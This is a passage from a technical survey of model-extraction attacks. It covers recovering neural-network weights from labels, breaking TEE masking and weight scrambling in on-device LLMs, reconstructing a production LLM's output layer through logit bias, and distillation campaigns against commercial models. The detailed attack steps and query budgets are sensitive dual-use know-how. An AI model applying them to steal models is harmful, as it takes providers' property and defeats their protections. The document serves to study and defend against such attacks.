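Recovering the neurons' signs was the main obstacle to running the attack on an ordinary trained network. Carlini and colleagues find each sign by moving along the decision boundary from a fold, once in the direction of the recovered weight vector and once in the opposite direction. On the side where the neuron is active, its changing output reaches later layers, so a neuron in one of those layers tends to switch after a shorter distance. The attacker compares the two distances at many folds and chooses the sign that most of the comparisons support.

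Each walk can take many queries because the attacker has to decide whether a bend comes from an earlier layer, a later layer or measurement error. If an earlier neuron has switched, the attacker has to measure the boundary's new direction before walking on. On a network that reads 28-by-28 images, this takes another 784 searches, or about 39,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this method needs about 100 folds per neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 in later layers, even with error-free measurements from inside the model.

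Ito and colleagues use the directions that the attacker has already measured. At a fold, the boundary's directions on the two sides are related by

v_on = v_off + β × w,

where w is the neuron's weight vector, mapped back to the network's input, and β is the neuron's effect on the difference between the two tied scores. The direction on the active side therefore contains a part that points along w. Since β can be positive or negative, the angle between v_on and w may be larger or smaller than usual, but across many folds it varies more than the angle on the inactive side. The attacker compares the spread on the two sides and takes the side with more spread as the active one.

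Trained networks distort these angles, so Ito and colleagues first correct for the mapping through earlier layers and for directions in which many neurons' weights cluster. After these corrections, they expect the cosine of the angle to have a variance of about 6/d on the active side and 2/d on the inactive side in a layer of width d. They subtract one squared cosine from the other at each fold. The difference has an average of 4/d and a variance of 80/d², so after N folds the average divided by its standard error is

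4 × √N / √80, or about 0.45 × √N.

The width cancels out, so about 45 folds per neuron should be enough for a result three standard errors from zero in a layer of any width.

The new method was tested on a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, given the exact weights of the earlier layers and the target layer's weights up to sign. With 50 folds per neuron, it got 506 of 510 signs right in layers two to five, and a further offline check corrected the other four. The walking method got 337 right with the same folds.

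This change reduces queries as well as computation, because the new method needs no walks and fewer folds. On the four-layer network with 64 hidden neurons, collecting 1,000 folds for each of the 48 neurons after the first layer would take about 13 billion queries at the rate Ito and colleagues later measured, more than twice as many as their whole attack used.

### Counts for complete extractions

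Ito and colleagues ran the full attack on four networks, each with 784 inputs, 10 classes and hidden layers of 16 neurons. Two classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and two classify clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The table gives each network's query count and ratios calculated from it. Parameter counts include biases.

| Network | Parameters | Intersection spaces | Total queries | Queries per space | Queries per parameter | Label agreement |
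|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, four hidden layers | 13,546 | 20,000 | 2^32.31 | 266,000 | 393,000 | 98.5% |
| Clothing, four hidden layers | 13,546 | 20,000 | 2^32.30 | 264,000 | 390,000 | 100.0% |
| Digits, six hidden layers | 14,090 | 400,000 | 2^36.62 | 264,000 | 7.5 million | 99.9% |
| Clothing, six hidden layers | 14,090 | 400,000 | 2^36.62 | 264,000 | 7.5 million | 99.7% |

Two extra layers add only 544 parameters, about 4% of the total, but the attack used 20 times as many queries. Each intersection space still took about 265,000 queries, so the whole increase came from collecting 400,000 spaces instead of 20,000.

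Collecting the spaces accounted for more than 99.8% of the queries in every run. The additional queries for a single layer ranged from about 140,000 in the first layer to about 13 million in the sixth layer of the clothing network. Recovering the weight vectors took between 25 seconds and 66 minutes. For networks of this size, the attacker's main constraint is therefore the number of queries, which a rate limit restricts.

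The attack recovered every neuron except those that were inactive on at least 99% of random inputs. Each recovered weight vector differed from the true one by at most about 10^−5 when both were scaled to length one. The agreement figures are for random noise, not real pictures.

Deeper networks need more spaces partly because their neurons are harder to tell apart. When Ito and colleagues analysed 20,000 spaces from each six-layer network, some layers yielded fewer than 16 genuine neurons. They suggest that there were too few spaces or that some of the missing neurons never switched on. Later layers also have fewer patterns of active neurons, so the attacker can mistake spaces from a neuron in the next layer for spaces from one in the target layer. This also happens when the model returns scores. With only labels, the attacker can also mistake a flat piece of the decision boundary for a neuron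 when several folds lie on it.

The attacker rejects the first kind by predicting other places where the supposed neuron should fold the decision boundary and querying the model there. The attacker detects the second kind offline, because the supposed weight vector lines up with directions already measured. The attacker looks for missing weights much as when the model returns scores, by following the fold until the relevant earlier neuron becomes active. These searches and checks add very few queries compared with the initial collection.

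Ito and colleagues chose both totals, and a smaller collection might have worked for the six-layer networks, so the twentyfold increase is not a measured minimum. If two more layers again required 20 times as many spaces, an eight-layer network of the same width would take about 2 trillion (2^41) queries, but results at only two depths cannot establish that pattern.

It may also be possible to reduce the 265,000 queries per space. The estimate of 78,000 covers only two measurements of the boundary's direction. The rest presumably goes to following the boundary, guiding the walk and making failed attempts. In a separate attack on a network with 64 inputs, Chen and colleagues collected about 300,000 folds for the second layer with 2^30.76 queries, or about 6,100 each. That is 47 queries for each input on each side, almost exactly what one search by halving takes. Ito and colleagues used about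 169. The two attacks may need different precision, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap suggests that the collection step could take fewer queries. Ito and colleagues also name that step as the one to improve.

### Does the number of queries grow exponentially with depth?

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that label-only extraction takes a polynomial number of queries. The claim assumes that an attacker can find folds for every neuron without much searching. But neurons that are almost always active (which they call persistent) or almost always inactive (dead) rarely switch, so they rarely produce folds.

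They looked for such neurons in networks with 20 layers of 256 neurons, trained on digits and clothing. In each layer they estimated how often the least frequently active neuron was on and how often the most frequently active neuron was off. Both frequencies fell roughly exponentially with depth. They then collected a million intersection points and found that the share belonging to a neuron was roughly proportional to

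2p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the neuron is active on a random input. This is the chance that the neuron is on for one of two random inputs and off for the other.

The value is 0.5 for a neuron that is active on half of inputs and about 0.000002 for one that is off on only one input in a million, so the second neuron's folds are 250,000 times rarer. In a network of 64 neurons where a typical neuron accounts for one fold in 64, the attacker would have to collect about 16 million folds to get one from the rare neuron. At 265,000 queries per fold, that takes about 4 trillion queries, and the attacker needs at least two folds for each neuron. If the probability keeps shrinking exponentially with depth, the number of queries grows exponentially too.

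The attacker can ignore a dead neuron because it contributes nothing to the output. Ignoring a persistent neuron causes errors in the next layer, because its output varies with the input and affects every neuron it feeds. Ito and colleagues left one persistent neuron out of the ninth layer and tried to recover the tenth. The error in the weights fell as they used more intersection points but then levelled off, so extra queries could not remove it. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker cannot choose the network's width.

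They then proposed a way around the problem, called cross-layer extraction. A persistent neuron's ReLU never blocks anything, so the neuron simply computes a linear function, w · y + b, of its layer's inputs y. Suppose it feeds a neuron in the next layer through a weight c, and let z be the outputs of the other neurons in its own layer, which feed the same next-layer neuron through the weights u. The next-layer neuron switches where

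u · z + c × (w · y + b) + b′ = 0,

with b′ as its own bias. This equation is linear in z and y together. The attacker treats the two as a single longer input, collects folds of the next-layer neuron and recovers u and c × w at the same time. They never need to see the persistent neuron switch.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, each next-layer neuron gives only a weighted sum of their weight vectors, so the attacker repeats the procedure with at least as many next-layer neurons as there are persistent ones. This gives a set of vectors equivalent to the originals, although it doesn't separate them. The copy can use that set and produce the same outputs because it has no ReLU on these neurons.

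In tests with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, Ito and colleagues recovered the right set of directions to within an angle of about 10^−8. Three or four folds were enough to check whether those folds belonged to the same next-layer neuron. Searching every group of three takes more computation than searching pairs, but no additional queries.

Cross-layer extraction reduces the number of queries because the attacker no longer waits for rare switches. In exchange, the copy can be wrong on inputs where a supposedly persistent neuron turns off or a supposedly dead one turns on. With n persistent and m dead neurons, each with a probability of at most ε of leaving its usual state, the copy is correct with probability at least

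1 − (n + m) × ε.

If 20 neurons each leave their usual state on at most one input in a million, they cause errors in the copy on at most one input in 50,000. An attacker who wants a working copy can accept that error rate. The exponential number of queries is mainly a barrier to an attacker who wants the copy to match the original on every input, so a provider shouldn't rely on depth alone to prevent extraction.

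Ito and colleagues describe both cross-layer extraction and the attack it extends as theoretical, because their analysis assumes that intersection points are measured without error. In the later end-to-end attack, they adapted the method to recover individual weights that they could not reach otherwise. None of the four- and six-layer networks had a persistent neuron, so the attack did not test the method on the case they designed it for. The twentyfold rise in queries between those networks must therefore have causes other than persistent neurons.

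### Faster sorting and convolutional networks

Before recovering weights, the attacker has to sort the folds by neuron, which used to take an impractical amount of computation for larger networks. Carlini and colleagues' method compares folds in pairs, and each comparison involves about twice as many vectors as the layer has inputs.

Chen and colleagues replaced this with two faster tests. The first compares two folds using only the two boundary directions at each. In the target layer's input space, the two directions at a fold differ by a multiple of the neuron's weight vector, so if both folds belong to the same neuron, the four directions span at most three dimensions instead of four. The second test estimates the neuron's weight vector from each fold and checks whether two estimates are nearly parallel. With 2,000 folds, it took about a minute, while the older method would have taken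 about 847 hours.

For the first layer of the 3,072-input CIFAR-10 network, Chen and colleagues estimate that the older method would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, to sort 100,000 folds. Their whole experiment on that layer took 6.4 hours. Both methods use the same number of queries, so the newer one saves only computation. That saving still matters for rate limits, because a provider can no longer rely on slow sorting to stop an attacker who has enough queries.

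The reported count for that experiment is only 2^22.77 queries, about 72 per fold, because the experiment used white-box access to find the folds. An outside attacker would have to measure each direction by bisection, which alone would take about 30 billion queries (2^34.8) for the same 100,000 folds.

The fully black-box experiment used a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. It recovered the weight vectors, up to sign, for the whole first layer with 2^24.30 queries and for the whole second layer with 2^30.76. In the third layer, it recovered 26 of the 64 neurons with 2^32.18 queries. The experiment was stopped there to keep the comparison with the older method practical, so these figures do not give the number of queries needed for a complete extraction.

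Chen and colleagues also extended label-only extraction to convolutional networks with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch of an image. They combine folds from different positions of a convolutional filter, since all of these folds carry information about the same filter weights. An attacker who instead treats each position as a separate neuron has to collect enough folds to get at least two at the same position. Combining positions should reduce the number of queries because it leaves fewer folds unused.

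The attack recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 2^30.96 queries, or about 2.1 billion. An earlier label-only attack by Sun and colleagues used 2^32.34 queries for the second layer alone. Their attack targeted a version of LeNet-5 with average pooling, so the 2.6-fold difference can't be attributed to combining positions alone. Neither result covers the fully connected layers at the end of the network.

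Label-only and score-based attacks can also be compared more closely on LeNet-5 than on the fully connected networks. An earlier attack on the max-pooling version recovered the same two layers from raw scores with 2^27.29 queries, or about 164 million. The label-only attack used about 13 times as many. By that measure, withholding the scores protects a provider about as much as dividing the rate limit by 13.

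## How many queries recover a single layer whose inputs or outputs are exposed?

Full recovery takes millions or billions of queries because the attacker sees only the first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs. Some systems also expose activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. An attacker who can read the activations entering and leaving a layer can recover that layer by solving linear equations, sometimes from fewer than a thousand readings.

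### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a layer has d inputs. Before any ReLU, each of its outputs has the form

output = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2 + … + a_dx_d + b.

For each output of a layer with d inputs, the attacker has to find d weights and one bias. Each input-output pair gives one equation in these d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent pairs determine them. Pairs are independent if no input vector is a combination of the others with coefficients that add up to one. Each pair includes every output, so the same d + 1 pairs recover the whole layer, however many outputs it has.

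Recovering a layer with 768 inputs, the width of the language model GPT-2 Small, takes 769 input-output pairs. At 30 inferences a second and one pair per inference, an attacker can collect them in about 26 seconds. If the layer also has 768 outputs, those pairs determine 590,592 parameters.

If the attacker can read the outputs only after a ReLU, a neuron gives a useful equation only when it is active. If neurons are active half the time, the attacker needs roughly twice as many input-output pairs. The attacker also needs some extra pairs to average out rounding errors with a least-squares fit.

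One inference often yields many input-output pairs. A language model applies the same layer to every token, so a 512-token prompt gives 512 pairs, and two such prompts can supply the 769 pairs. Convolutional networks also yield many pairs per image because they apply each filter at many positions. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, and a 56-by-56 grid of positions gives 3,136 pairs from one image. A rate limit on prompts or images can therefore let an attacker collect many more pairs than the number of queries it allows.

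### What the attacker has to see

To recover the layer this way, the attacker must be able to read the activations. Many designs add random numbers, called a mask, to activations before they leave the secure hardware and remove the mask's effect when the result comes back. If every mask is new and completely random, the masked values carry no information about the activations, so the attacker has no input-output pairs from which to solve for the weights.

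The inputs also have to span the layer's input space. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) found in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that GPT-2 Small's final activations occupy only 757 of their 768 dimensions. Observing the model's responses to ordinary prompts can therefore show how its last layer maps those 757 directions, but not the other 11. A copy of the layer recovered this way still gives the right outputs for ordinary prompts, because their activations stay within the 757 directions.

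An attacker who can feed activations straight into a layer avoids this problem. An input of all zeros returns the biases. An input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere returns the weights attached to that position, plus the biases. Recovering the whole layer therefore takes d + 1 queries, where d is the number of input positions.

### Networks split between secure hardware and ordinary memory

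If a split network shields one linear layer between two exposed ones and does not mask the activations, the device's owner can read the layer's inputs and outputs and needs only d + 1 input-output pairs to recover it. If the network shields several layers in a row, the owner sees only the first layer's inputs and the last layer's outputs, and has to attack those layers together as a small network that returns scores.

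A third possibility is to shield the last layer and return only a label, so that the attacker can see the layer's inputs but not its numerical outputs. For a last layer with 512 inputs and ten classes, the attacker could locate 512 points on each of nine boundaries between classes, at about 50 queries per point. That takes about 230,000 queries, or a little over two hours at 30 a second, plus a few more to put the nine boundaries on a common scale. This rough estimate assumes that the secure hardware accepts any activations the owner supplies.

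The attacker may not need to solve for the shielded layers. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) attacked five kinds of split design. They started with a public model of the same architecture, copied the victim's exposed weights into it, and trained the result on labels from the victim. They assumed that the victim returned only labels, which was true of all 24 Android apps they checked, and that the number of queries was less than 1% of the size of the training set. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the limit is fewer than 500 queries, which would take at most about 17 seconds at 30 queries a second.

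The table gives the copy's accuracy for ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. The last column compares the copy's accuracy with what the attacker achieves when the whole model is shielded, averaged over three networks and four datasets.

| What the secure hardware holds | Copy's accuracy | Average relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 4.28 |
| The last layer | 87.6% | 3.92 |
| The first four layers | 93.9% | 4.03 |
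| The largest 1% of weights, and the ReLUs | 89.9% | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 3.76 |
| The ReLUs, with scrambled weights outside | 91.6% | 4.28 |
| The whole model | 19.9% | 1.00 |

With the same few hundred labels but no exposed weights, the copy reached only about 20%. Most of the copy's accuracy therefore comes from weights the attacker can read without any queries, so a stricter rate limit would not change that. Shielding more of the network would help, but for the four designs with an adjustable split, Zhang and colleagues had to move between 82% and 95% of the computation into secure hardware, on average, to bring the attack down to the level of the last row.

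Their alternative, TEESlice, splits the model before training it. The exposed part is a public model that never sees private data, while small added pieces learn the private task and stay in secure hardware. TEESlice also masks the activations. In their tests with 50 to 30,000 queries, the attacker's copy showed no significant difference in accuracy from one made when the whole model was shielded. An attacker on TEESlice has to rely on distillation, so the number of queries matters again.

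### Scrambled weights in language models

Many split designs for language models keep only the light operations in secure hardware and leave the big matrix multiplications to an ordinary GPU, which works with scrambled weights and masked activations. The secure hardware then unscrambles each result. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can undo most of this scrambling by looking at the weights.

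Their attack needs a model that its owner fine-tuned (trained further) from a public one. Each column of a weight matrix is a vector with a direction and a length. Fine-tuning barely changes the vectors' directions, and the common scrambling methods only shuffle and rescale the vectors. The attacker matches each scrambled column with the public column closest to it in direction, which takes no queries. The attacker then corrects the lengths by training the copy on answers from the victim model, again numbering less than 1% of the training set. Wang and colleagues report more than 98% accuracy in both steps. The copies performed 1.67 times as well as copies made without access to the weights, compared with 1.70 times for an attack on unprotected weights.

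They also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which withstood their own attack. It changes the columns' directions by adding a different multiple of one secret vector to each. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed how to break it without any queries. Because every column contains some of the same secret vector, the attacker can find that vector's direction by analysing all the columns together. The attacker then removes it and matches what is left with the public model. This identified at least 99.92% of the columns in all six tests, and the rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs.

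Using more secret vectors weakens the attack but also increases the secure hardware's workload. When Liu, Ouyang and colleagues raised the number from 64 to 512 in one test, agreement fell from 95.5% to 48.1%, although they could still match 99.98% of the columns.

*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, September 2026) extended this line of attack to combinations of shuffling, scaling and the kinds of mask that take less computation. Designers often change the scrambling keys every few rounds to stop attackers from collecting many observations under one key. To get around this, Zhou and colleagues record the differently scrambled versions and combine them, then train on labelled data amounting to at most 1% of the original training set.

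A completely random mask on the weights would stop this, but removing its effect takes the secure hardware as much work as the original multiplication, so the designer would gain nothing by using the GPU. Zhou and colleagues propose two kinds of scrambling that require less computation and that reduced the copy's accuracy, on average, to what an attacker gets from queries alone. They tested these only against their existing attack, so an attack designed for the new scrambling might do better. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, also describes earlier schemes as either slow or insecure.

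### When the masks repeat

Masking activations is similarly slow, because the secure hardware needs the product of a mask m and the layer's weights to remove the mask. For one large layer of LLaMA-3 8B, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found that computing this product took more than 70 milliseconds per token, or over two seconds across the model's 32 layers. A faster method is to prepare K random vectors and their products with the weights in advance, then build every mask as a new combination of those vectors. With K = 10, the time per layer falls to 0.23 milliseconds.

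All the masks then lie in the same ten-dimensional space, and an attacker can filter them out. Saini and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulation of TransLinkGuard, a design that leaves shuffled weights on the GPU and keeps the shuffling order secret. The attacker first sends about K all-zero inputs to the masking step. Each answer is a pure mask, so together they reveal the masks' space. The attacker then sends d inputs with a single 1, removes the part of each answer that lies in that space, and sees where the 1 has moved. From these positions, the attacker learns the shuffling order and can recover the layer's weights.

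| Model | Layer inputs | Calls to the masking step | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 | 100.7 minutes |

The attacker repeats the process for the other layers. The rebuilt LLaMA-3 8B scored exactly the same as the original on a set of maths problems.

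Increasing K adds few queries. On secure hardware with 128 MB of memory, LLaMA-3 8B has room for at most about 56 prepared vectors per layer, which would raise the query count from 14,346 to about 14,392. A rate limit also adds little protection, because the model itself calls the masking step in every layer for every token. The protected model ran at 18 tokens a second in the paper's tests, and an attacker held to that rate would finish a layer in about 13 minutes.

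The attacker must insert chosen activations, and secure hardware can test for this tampering by mixing in inputs whose answers it already knows. But the systems Soter and TSQP also build these test inputs from a fixed set of prepared vectors. Soter uses ten, and Saini and colleagues could recognise its tests after observing two sets of slightly more than ten inferences each. An attacker can then answer the tests correctly and tamper with everything else.

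### The output layer of a commercial language model

The last layer of a language model can leak even when the attacker sees only its outputs. This layer multiplies h activations by a matrix W to produce l logits, one for each token in the vocabulary, so every list of logits is a combination of the same h columns of W. The vocabulary size l is much larger than h (32,000 versus 4,096 in LLaMA 7B). Once the attacker has logits for h independent prompts, further prompts add no new directions, so counting the directions gives the model's width h.

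The attacker can also recover W from the same logits, up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix. These outputs don't determine this matrix because the layer's inputs stay hidden. With complete logits, the whole attack takes slightly more than h queries. On six open models, Carlini and colleagues recovered the width to within one in every case except GPT-2 Small, where they measured the 757 dimensions that the model uses.

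Commercial services didn't return complete logits. In January 2024, OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) for the five likeliest tokens. It also let users add a bias to chosen tokens' logits. By pushing four tokens at a time into the top five next to a reference token, the attacker could read four logits per query, relative to the reference. For the whole layer, that gives

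queries ≈ h × l / 4.

Recovering the layer from OpenAI's ada, which has a width h of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, would take about 13 million queries. Finding only the width takes far fewer because the attacker needs only slightly more than h logits from each prompt.

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed the widths. Carlini and colleagues report these upper bounds:

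| Model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost | Queries for the whole layer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 2 million | $1 | 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 4 million | $2 | 40 million | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 4 million | $2 | 4 million (estimate) | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 40 million | $200 | 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 40 million | $800 | 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

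"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports extracting the whole layer only for ada and babbage. Its figure of 4 million queries for babbage-002's whole layer is probably a misprint, because it equals the figure for finding the width alone, while the cost is six times as high.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack, either to block it or to make it more expensive. One option was to stop users from combining logit bias with log-probabilities. Withholding log-probabilities would not have been enough, because an attacker could still adjust the biases until a different token ranked first. The best version of that attack took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the 0.25 needed with log-probabilities. Removing logit bias would have stopped all the attacks the researchers tested, but customers who used it to control the model's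 output would have lost that option.

Carlini and colleagues also considered capping the number of logit-bias queries for any one prompt at h/5, because the attacker needs at least h logits from each prompt. For a width h of 4,096, the cap would be 819 queries. However, the provider would have to set the cap without revealing h, and track prompts across all its users to catch an attacker with several accounts.

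The models and prices in the table are out of date, but the method still works in 2026 on any interface that returns complete logits or enough information to reconstruct them. It recovers only the last layer, which in LLaMA 7B holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to earlier layers.

### Where no usable limit helps

Several of these attacks need no more queries than ordinary use, which any usable limit has to allow. An attacker who sees unmasked activations on both sides of a linear layer can recover the layer in a few prompts. If the activations are masked but the masks are reused, recovering a LLaMA-3 8B layer takes 14,346 calls, which correspond to about 11,000 words of English text. A regular user could get through that in days. Even a lifetime quota would prevent these two attacks only if it were too small for normal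 use. An attacker who can read a fine-tuned model's weights in a form they can match to the public original needs a few hundred queries or none.

A device also exposes the last layer's outputs when it passes complete logits to software outside the secure hardware. For a model of width 4,096, slightly more than 4,096 generated tokens are then enough to reveal the last layer. Generating them takes about two and a quarter minutes at 30 tokens a second.

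The 2024 API released only a few logits at a time, so extracting ada's last layer required 20 million queries. At one query a second, they would have taken about 231 days, so a rate limit could have delayed the attack considerably. With complete logits, extracting the same layer at that rate would have taken about 17 minutes.

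## How many queries does it take to train a copy?

Distillation has no minimum query count. An attacker who trains a copy can stop at any point and use the answers collected so far, whereas one who runs out of queries halfway through recovering weights has solved for some layers but has no working network. More answers usually make a better copy, but each extra thousand tends to improve it less than the thousand before. The attacker therefore chooses the query count, and a rate limit restricts how good the copy can get while the original is still worth copying.

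### How the copy learns

A distiller trains a new model to give the same answers as the target. Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, define the attacker's task as finding the copy f_s that minimises

the average of L(f_s(x), f_t(x)) over inputs x drawn from Q,

where f_t is the target, L measures how much two answers differ, and Q is the distribution of inputs that the attacker sends. The formula covers no other inputs. A copy trained on the target's answers about animals may agree with it on animals and disagree on buildings.

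Each additional query helps less because the attacker sees only a sample of the model's answers. The copy learns to match those answers, and the attacker hopes it will match the rest. Cheng and colleagues derive a limit on how far performance on the sample can differ from performance on the whole distribution. For many kinds of model, limits of this type shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of queries, so halving the limit takes four times as many queries. An attacker who starts with 10,000 queries needs 40,000 to halve the limit and 160,000 to halve it again. Real copies may not follow this curve, and many do better than the limit guarantees.

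Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used "distillation" in 2015 for training one model to match another's probabilities. The term now also covers training on any other output of a stronger model, including plain text, for which the newsletter's preferred term is "synthetic data". Attacks on image classifiers can be of either kind, depending on whether the service returns scores. Attacks on commercial language models mostly use plain text.

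### What a budget buys from an image classifier

Query counts for the same task can differ by a factor of several thousand, depending mainly on what data the attacker already has. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of copying a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. An attacker with no images uses 20 million queries, while one who has 3,000 images from the same source as the training data (5% of the dataset) can extract a model with 3,000 queries.

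The 20-million figure comes from a data-free attack published by Truong and colleagues in 2021. The attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to produce inputs on which the outputs of the copy and the target differ as much as possible. The attacker queries the target on those inputs, trains the copy on the target's outputs and repeats the process. Kariyappa and colleagues proposed a similar method, MAZE, in the same year. Both attacks need so many queries because the generator starts with no information about what a useful image looks like. Knockoff Nets, by Orekondy and colleagues (2019), instead sends the target real images from a dataset collected for another purpose.

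A simple example from Shafran and colleagues shows why related data saves queries. Suppose the border between a classifier's two classes is the line y = αx, and the attacker cares only about values of x between 20 and 80. If the same line continues outside that range, the attacker needs only two data points, from anywhere, to find α. If the border changes direction below 20 and above 80, an attacker who doesn't know which range matters has to learn the whole border, which has five parameters and takes at least six points. With two further pieces on each side, there are nine parameters and the minimum rises to ten, while an attacker who knows the right range still needs only two.

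Random inputs rarely fall in the right range for a real classifier. Shafran and colleagues estimate the probability that a random input resembles the training data at 0.00001% (one in ten million) for their CIFAR-10 models and 0.01% for MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. If an attacker could learn only from inputs that resemble the training data, collecting 3,000 useful CIFAR-10 images at random would take about 30 billion queries. A generator needs far fewer, partly because it improves as it runs and partly because ordinary classifiers reveal something even on unfamiliar inputs.

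To measure how much attackers gain from those strange inputs, Shafran and colleagues built a hybrid target. It returned the original model's answer when that model was confident, and otherwise the answer of a different model with its own class boundaries. The success of attacks on the hybrid depended on how much real data the attacker had, and only a larger query budget could make up for a lack of it. Even with ordinary targets, adding unrelated images to a set of related ones had only a minor effect. The attacker's data also mattered more than the method for choosing queries.

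They go on to argue that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat. Copying a model saves money only if

attacker's queries × (price per answer + cost per input) < owner's examples × (price per label + cost per input).

Labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images at Amazon's price of 4 cents each would cost $2,400, and collecting them costs almost nothing. The 20-million-query attack therefore saves money only if each answer costs less than $0.00012, while the 3,000-query attack breaks even at 80 cents an answer. At the price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries that Hanzlik and colleagues quoted, the two attacks would cost $30,000 and $4.50. But the $4.50 attack requires the attacker to already have suitable images and uses the target only to label them.

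This argument is persuasive for CIFAR-10, whose images anyone can label. It is weaker when a correct answer requires a radiologist or an experienced programmer, because the attacker then needs to supply only the questions and gets the expensive answers from the target model.

Cheng and colleagues also doubt the assumption that attackers lack suitable data, which many defences rely on when they look for queries that don't resemble the training data. By 2025, developers were training many large models on huge, varied public datasets, and an attacker could obtain similar data. With such data, an attacker would likely need a number of queries closer to thousands than to 20 million, and those queries would be hard to tell from a customer's.

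### Labels, scores and starting points

The budgets above assume score access. A copy can also learn from labels alone, but it learns less from each answer. Suppose the target gives a photograph a 51% chance of showing a dog and a 49% chance of showing a wolf. The scores show that the photograph is almost on the border between the two classes, but the label would be "dog" even if the photograph were far from the border. To locate the border equally well from labels, the attacker has to send more images close to it.

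Withholding scores probably hinders data-free attacks most. Their generator improves by learning how small changes to an image affect the target's answer, and small changes usually don't change the label. An attacker who already has suitable images doesn't need that information. The effect of withholding scores on the number of queries needed for distillation therefore varies, whereas recovering two layers of LeNet-5 requires a 13-fold increase in queries.

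The copy's starting point can matter as much as the number of queries. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a few hundred labels produced a good copy only when the attacker could also start from exposed weights of the target. A public model can already recognise common shapes and textures, so starting from one also saves queries. It saves fewer than exposed weights do, since the poor copies in those tests had started from a public model.

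Even an unlimited budget doesn't guarantee perfect agreement, because training is partly random.

### Reported campaigns against commercial language models

For commercial language models, the largest published counts come from companies that investigated their own customers. These counts cover the queries that the company noticed from the accused customers, which may be more or fewer than a good copy needs.

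Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The breadth of the questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. It does not name the sender of these prompts, but attributes extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world.

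Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax. The exchanges focused on coding, reasoning and tool use. Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the three operations had lasted from weeks to months.

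Anthropic later reported larger counts. In June, it told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated over 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave totals for five companies. The table adds a daily average calculated from each total.

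| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The Alibaba figures for June and September cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The Alibaba campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 35 a second. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July was about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported in February. The campaigns may have grown that much, but Anthropic may also have become better at finding them.

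None of these totals covers all the model outputs a company collected. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai as having taken data from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, but Anthropic can count only the exchanges with Claude. Companies can also get some training data without making new queries. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

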